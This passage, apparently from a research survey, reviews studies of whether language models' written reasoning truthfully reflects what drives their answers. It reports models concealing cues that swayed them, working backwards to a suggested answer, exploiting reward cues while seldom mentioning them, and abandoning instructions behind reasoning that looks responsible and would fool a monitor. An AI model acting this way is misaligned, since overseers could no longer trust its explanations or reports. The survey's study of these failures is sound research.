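The last step supplies the baseline, which is needed because anyone who writes this notice will think about lorries. Suppose the model's thought contains ten points, the writer's transcript contains eight, and four match. Precision is 0.40, recall is 0.50 and F1 is 0.44. If other writers' transcripts also contain eight points and an average of three match, F1 is 0.33. Only the difference of 0.11 is specific to this writer. If that difference varied between writers with a standard deviation of 0.2, its average over 60 writers would have a standard error of about 0.03, so the test could detect a difference of 0.11.

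Two further comparisons would help to interpret the score. A person could reconstruct the thinking from the same folder and notice, as the students did for *COIG-Writer*, and a model could write its thought from the folder alone. If the thought written from the folder alone scored just as well, seeing the notice would not have made the model's thought more faithful. In all of these comparisons, recall would be more reliable than precision, because the writer may have thought of points that they didn't mention in the transcript.

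Recordings can't reveal causes that the writers don't notice, but researchers can supply a cause. Before the writers start, researchers could give half of them, chosen at random, a private note saying that the council is afraid of being sued, and give the other half a note saying that local shopkeepers are angry about lost trade. The model then reads each finished notice and decides which note its writer received. Guessing would be right about half the time, and would get 42 or more of the 60 right in less than 1% of attempts. If both the model and human readers do no better than guessing, the notices may not contain enough information to show which note the writer received.

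## Whether models explain their own answers truthfully

Researchers can control one influence on a text by giving a private note to half the writers. When the writer is a model, they can also run the same model twice, once with the note and once without, and check its explanation against the difference between the two texts.

Many people already accept such explanations without checking them. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought treated them as a way to see how a model reaches its answers. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

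### Adding a cue that changes the answer

Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, set the pattern for most later tests. They added hints to the prompt that pointed to one answer, such as a supposed expert's opinion or worked examples whose answers were always in the same position. The hints swayed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, describes this as a test of a simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning alone produces the answer.

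Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gives a clear recent version of the procedure:

1. Ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Pick one of the wrong options at random, and ask again with a cue that points to it.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the option that the cue suggested.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning in those cases acknowledges the cue.

The score is the share of switches in which the model acknowledges the cue. A model that follows every cue and acknowledges each one scores 100%, so the score doesn't measure how easily a model is misled by cues.

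Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) had already applied this kind of test to models trained to reason at length, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Their six kinds of cue included an answer key in the question's metadata and information supposedly obtained without permission. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the cue tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space can't fully explain the omissions. Training that rewarded correct answers improved the rates a little, but the gains soon levelled off. When training taught models to exploit a cue for reward, they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which models wrote that they saw no hint and then gave the hinted answer.

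Young put 498 questions, with cues added, to 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights. The cues changed the answer in 10,276 of 35,856 attempts. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do consistently better. The rates also depended on the cue and on the method of judging.

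| Cue | Claude as judge | Keywords, then three other judges |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer that the grading program expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The second method begins with a search for phrases such as "the professor believes", and any match counts as an acknowledgement. Claude, by contrast, had to decide whether the reasoning depended on the cue. A model might write that a professor favours B, then work through the options anyway and reach B by a separate argument. The keyword search would count this as an acknowledgement, but Claude might not.

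DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Chen's. Young's cues were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and DeepSeek may have updated the model between the two tests. Percentages from different studies therefore aren't comparable.

Some of the switches may also have been unrelated to the cue. With four options, a model that changes its answer for another reason has about one chance in three of landing on the suggested one. Its reasoning would then look unfaithful for leaving out a cue that had no effect. *CRoS* (2026) describes a stricter test that uses only open-ended questions the model answers correctly without the cue. With open-ended questions, the model is less likely to match the hinted answer by luck.

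Reasoning models write out their thinking before replying to the user, and the two can differ sharply. Young's keyword search found the cue in about 87.5% of the thinking but only 28.6% of the replies. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but replies to multiple-choice questions are often short, and the model may drop the cue along with most of its other working. Either way, someone who reads only the reply will usually not learn about the cue.

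### Contradictions without a cue

A planted cue is artificial, and models may behave differently on ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models pairs of plain questions that must have opposite answers. For example, they asked whether the Ajay River is south of the Salar de Arizaro and whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River.

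Gemini 2.5 Flash answered no to the first question 198 times out of 200, and no to the second 126 times out of 200. On the first question, it reasoned correctly that the river is in India, in the Northern Hemisphere, and that the Salar is a salt flat in Argentina, in the Southern. On the second, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents. A reader who saw only one of these arguments might accept it, but together they suggest that the model leaned towards no and produced whichever argument supported that answer.

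The researchers tested 4,834 pairs, with ten attempts at each question. They counted a pair as unfaithful only if it met three conditions:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- The model leaned towards yes or towards no on that type of question in general.
- The model did worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a small thinking budget, had two such pairs (0.04%). The rate was 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini. Earlier versions of the research, which included more ambiguous questions, found rates of 3.2% to 19.6%.

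These rates are much lower than Chen's, but they have a different denominator. Chen and colleagues counted omissions only among answers that a cue had changed, while Arcuschin and colleagues divided by all the pairs, including the many on which the model had no trouble.

Some of the contradictions may arise because rewording a question leads a model to recall different facts, in which case its reasoning could be an accurate record of poor recall. But in the typical model, about 18% of the unfaithful pairs used the same facts but a different argument. The researchers also found traces of the lean in the models' internal activity before the reasoning began.

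A second experiment used problems from the Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem is to find every positive integer n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The final answer, n = 1, is correct, but no such examination appears in the response. When the researchers showed the model this step in a separate conversation, it called the step invalid.

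They classify such leaps as unfaithful. The leap may still be a true record of how the model reached its answer, since a model can generalise from one failed case, even if this is a poor method. The claim to have examined the constraints is harder to defend.

### Changing one fact at a time

*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) compares the facts a model cites with the facts that change its answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 had to choose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, character and age, but never gender. The researchers then swapped the applicants' genders and changed nothing else. If skills, character and age had determined the choice, GPT-3.5 should still have favored the 26-year-old. Instead, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of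 the time, and its explanations still never mentioned gender.

To turn this into a score, the researchers measure two quantities for each fact in a question. The *causal effect* is how far the model's answers move when the fact changes:

CE = average of D(answers to the changed question ‖ answers to the original question)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another and is 0 when they are identical. For the nurses, the split between the two applicants moved from 26/74 to 70/30, so the formula gives

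0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.74) ≈ 0.42

The *explanation-implied effect* is the share of explanations that present the fact as a reason, which was 0 for gender. The faithfulness score is the correlation between this share and the fact's actual effect on the answer. A score of 1 means that explanations cite facts in proportion to their effects, and a score near 0 means that how often they cite a fact has little relation to its effect.

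| Model | Social-bias questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Each score is based on only 30 questions, and the plausible range for Claude's medical score is 0.01 to 0.59, so the ranking of the models may be due to chance. The individual cases are more informative. One medical question is about the long-term treatment of a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice and is refusing food. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answer most, with an effect of 0.32, but Claude never cited it in its explanations. It always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07, so a doctor who relied on the explanations would have double-checked her vital signs instead of her mental state.

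An explanation can also leave out a well-meant influence. When asked which of two men helping with a bake sale was incompetent, one rich and one low-income, GPT-4o declined to choose, saying the evidence was ambiguous. But when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often picked the man who was asking for help. They infer that safety training made the model cautious about social class, though its explanations didn't mention this caution.

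Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, found that a model's explanations help observers predict its answers to altered questions. The two results are compatible, because an explanation that cites age and skills may help observers predict the model's answer when those change and still mislead them about the effect of gender.

### Beliefs that come before the reasoning

A model may favour an answer before it writes any reasoning. Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured this in three small models by first having them answer multiple-choice questions directly. They treat the probabilities of the options as the model's prior belief, B. A belief is strong if most of the probability falls on one option. With x for the question, z for the reasoning and y for the answer, the process has two stages:

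P(z, y | x, B) = P(z | x, B) × P(y | x, z, B)

B appears in both factors because it can affect both what the model writes and how much the model relies on what it wrote. The most detailed results, for Mistral-7B on commonsense questions, showed both effects. When the belief was strong, the reasoning was shorter, gave fewer grounds for rejecting the other options, and more often supported the original answer. Its content also had less influence on the final choice.

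Each model then received reasoning from a different model that supported an option the receiving model had not favoured. On commonsense questions, Mistral-7B followed OLMo2-7B's reasoning 83% of the time when its own belief was weak, but only 51% when it was strong.

When a model was confident in a wrong answer, writing out its reasoning seldom corrected it, though keeping a confident answer is sensible if such answers are usually right. Reasoning raised Mistral's accuracy in algebra from 22% to 34%, but on commonsense questions its accuracy fell from 71% to 69%.

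The effect resembles anchoring on a visible answer, except that the answer comes from the model's training rather than the prompt. However, the evidence is mostly correlational and comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that wrote their reasoning once without reviewing it.

### Looking inside the model

All these tests infer causes from a model's behaviour. Anthropic looked for causes directly by tracing the computation Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. The model's explanation, that it carried the 1, did not match that computation. In the same research, the model's written steps were accurate when it needed the square root of 0.64. Its internal activity included the step it had written down, finding the square root of 64.

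When asked for the cosine of 23,423, which it can't easily calculate, the model sometimes claimed to have done the calculation, but the researchers found no sign of one. In another version, the last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The model worked backwards from 4 and gave the cosine as 0.8, though it is about 0.755. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to match.

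Anthropic's method captures only part of the computation, so it may miss a calculation that the model performed. Understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words also takes a few hours of human effort. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) try to automate this work. Their program describes a model's internal activity in words at each token of its reasoning, and a classifier learns which patterns accompany unfaithful reasoning and where the unfaithful reasoning begins. Such a classifier learns from labelled examples, so it will also learn any mistakes in the labels.

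Researchers can also train a model to describe itself. Li and colleagues found that a small amount of training can produce this ability in models that lack it. They take a model's advantage in explaining its own features as evidence of privileged access. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) offers a simpler explanation, which is that a model already works in its own internal format while any other model has to translate. On this view, the advantage is real but isn't introspection in the psychological sense. For checking a model, the accuracy of the description matters more than whether it counts as introspection. Still, describing what a feature responds to is a different task from explaining why the model gave a particular answer.

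A model can also predict its own behaviour without observing its own workings. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes training Qwen3-8B to begin its responses to certain prompts with arbitrary words from a list of 50. Although training had not included questions about what its first word would be, the model had learned to predict it when asked. The researchers' explanation is that the model had learned to associate a prompt with a word, and gave the same word when the question was about itself.

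### What an omission proves

When reasoning leaves out a cue that changed the answer, there are two possible explanations. The cue may have changed the answer directly, leaving the reasoning with nothing to do. Or it may have changed the reasoning, which then changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separate these by mixing questions and reasoning from different runs. Let p be the probability that the model gives the suggested answer:

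Direct effect = p(question with cue, original reasoning) − p(plain question, original reasoning)

Indirect effect = p(plain question, reasoning written with cue) − p(plain question, original reasoning)

Suppose p is 5% for the plain question with its original reasoning. Adding only the cue to the question raises p to 25%, a direct effect of 20 points. Swapping in only the reasoning written under the cue's influence raises p from 5% to 45%, an indirect effect of 40 points. More of the cue's influence therefore passes through the reasoning.

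Zaman and Srivastava applied this to reasoning that never mentioned the cue. When the cue was a professor's opinion, they found an indirect effect in all three small models they tested, on all three sets of questions. When metadata revealed the answer, the direct effect was usually larger, which is consistent with reasoning written to justify an answer already chosen.

In a simpler test, they replaced the reasoning with three dots. In many settings, this changed more than 20% of the answers whose reasoning had left out the cue, and in one setting it changed 60%. The test derives from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which added mistakes to models' reasoning or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answers changed. The answers depended heavily on the reasoning for some tasks and very little for others.

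Reasoning can affect a model's answer without being a truthful account of it, because it can omit a cue that influenced the reasoning. If a professor's opinion biases the argument towards B, and the argument then leads the model to B, the argument helped to cause the answer but doesn't mention the opinion that biased it. This indirect effect shows that the steps matter, but a reader who wants to know whether the professor's opinion mattered is still misled.

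Zaman and Srivastava reply that many omissions occur because a short text can't list every influence on a computation. They predicted that, if so, more attempts would produce more mentions. After 16 attempts, the chance of at least one mention of the professor reached nearly 90% for Gemma-3-4B. It stayed below 50% for the two other small models, and it hardly rose for the metadata cue or for a cue that marked the answer with black squares.

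The 90% figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if each attempt has a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, 16 attempts will include at least one mention 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶), whatever the reason for the omissions in the other attempts. A user also normally sees only one attempt. Only 36% of the mentions reported by the judging model were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The three-dots result still held when the researchers kept only reasoning that contained none of the cue's words.

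### Tasks that need the written steps

In Lanham's tests, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most tasks, possibly because they could answer without it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to succeed, and that otherwise models may continue reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that answers depend more on the written reasoning when problems require more computation, and in models trained specifically to reason.

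METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested this with clues of varying difficulty in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). The models received math problems too hard for them, each with a clue to the answer. The answers were whole numbers rather than multiple-choice options, so the models had little chance of guessing them. Some clues gave the answer directly, while others had to be worked out. One was an email about a donkey that bites 3 inches off a piece of pasta and leaves 8, with the target answer given as 4 more than the pasta's original length. The original length is 11 inches, so the answer is 15.

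METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model could not have used the clue without writing out steps. It found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its main steps nor mentioned the clue, and METR may have mislabelled those.

METR's relaxed definition of faithfulness is generous. For example, if the clue gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2, a model might write that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, then add 7 and answer 23. METR counts this as faithful in the relaxed sense because the model shows the calculation, even though the dream is false. Under a strict definition, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, the models were unreliable even when the clues were hard. So when a model needs to write out its steps, readers can see them, but the model may still misstate where they came from.

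The steps may be enough for monitoring. In METR's test, OpenAI's o3 read each model's reasoning without seeing the clue and judged whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs with clues and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those without. It caught about 99% even when the clue was simple enough to use without written working. The test's design probably made detection easier, since a correct answer to an impossibly hard problem looks suspicious without a derivation. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet otherwise ignored many clues more than 85% of the time. If misbehaviour occurred in only one run in a thousand, as it might in real use, a detector this accurate would raise about 38 false alarms for each real case.

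### What recent models leave out

The newer model acknowledged more of the cues that changed its answers in both of Young's comparisons within a model family. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged 89.9%, compared with 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 68.3%, compared with 56.3% for QwQ-32B. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend.

*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) describes a failure that a search for missing cues wouldn't catch. Models had to stay faithful to a source document but sometimes overrode it. In 65.1% of its chains of thought about opposing sources, Claude Sonnet argued that the source was misinformation and then gave an unfaithful output. This reasoning looks responsible, so a monitor without the original instruction couldn't tell that the model had abandoned its task. GPT-4o most often failed by discussing the document's structure without mentioning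 the override. DeepSeek-V3 was faithful 81.3% of the time.

Models that work as agents also report to users on what they have done. If a report left out an obstacle, such as a missing file, the omission would be much easier to catch than a hidden bias, because a log of the agent's actions can show whether the file was missing without anyone having to work out what caused the model's answer.

### Explaining one's own text and someone else's

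GPT-3.5's explanations of its hiring choices were fluent and sensible, and so was the invented monologue in which the council worries about the drive to the hospital. Models learn to write both from human explanations, which often give conventional reasons because people have limited knowledge of their own. Fluency is therefore weak evidence that either is true. Researchers could swap two words and rerun the model to expose the omission about gender, but they can't rerun the council's decision to check the monologue.

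Researchers could, however, have a model explain its own text and a second copy reconstruct the thinking behind the same text. The model could write a notice about a cracked bridge after reading several documents, including a private note that the council is afraid of being sued. Repeated runs without the note would show how it changed the notice. The model would then explain its notice, and the second copy, given the notice and every document except the note, would try to reconstruct the thinking behind it. If the model's explanations mentioned the fear of a lawsuit no more often than the copy's reconstructions did, the model's access to the real cause would have added nothing to its explanations.
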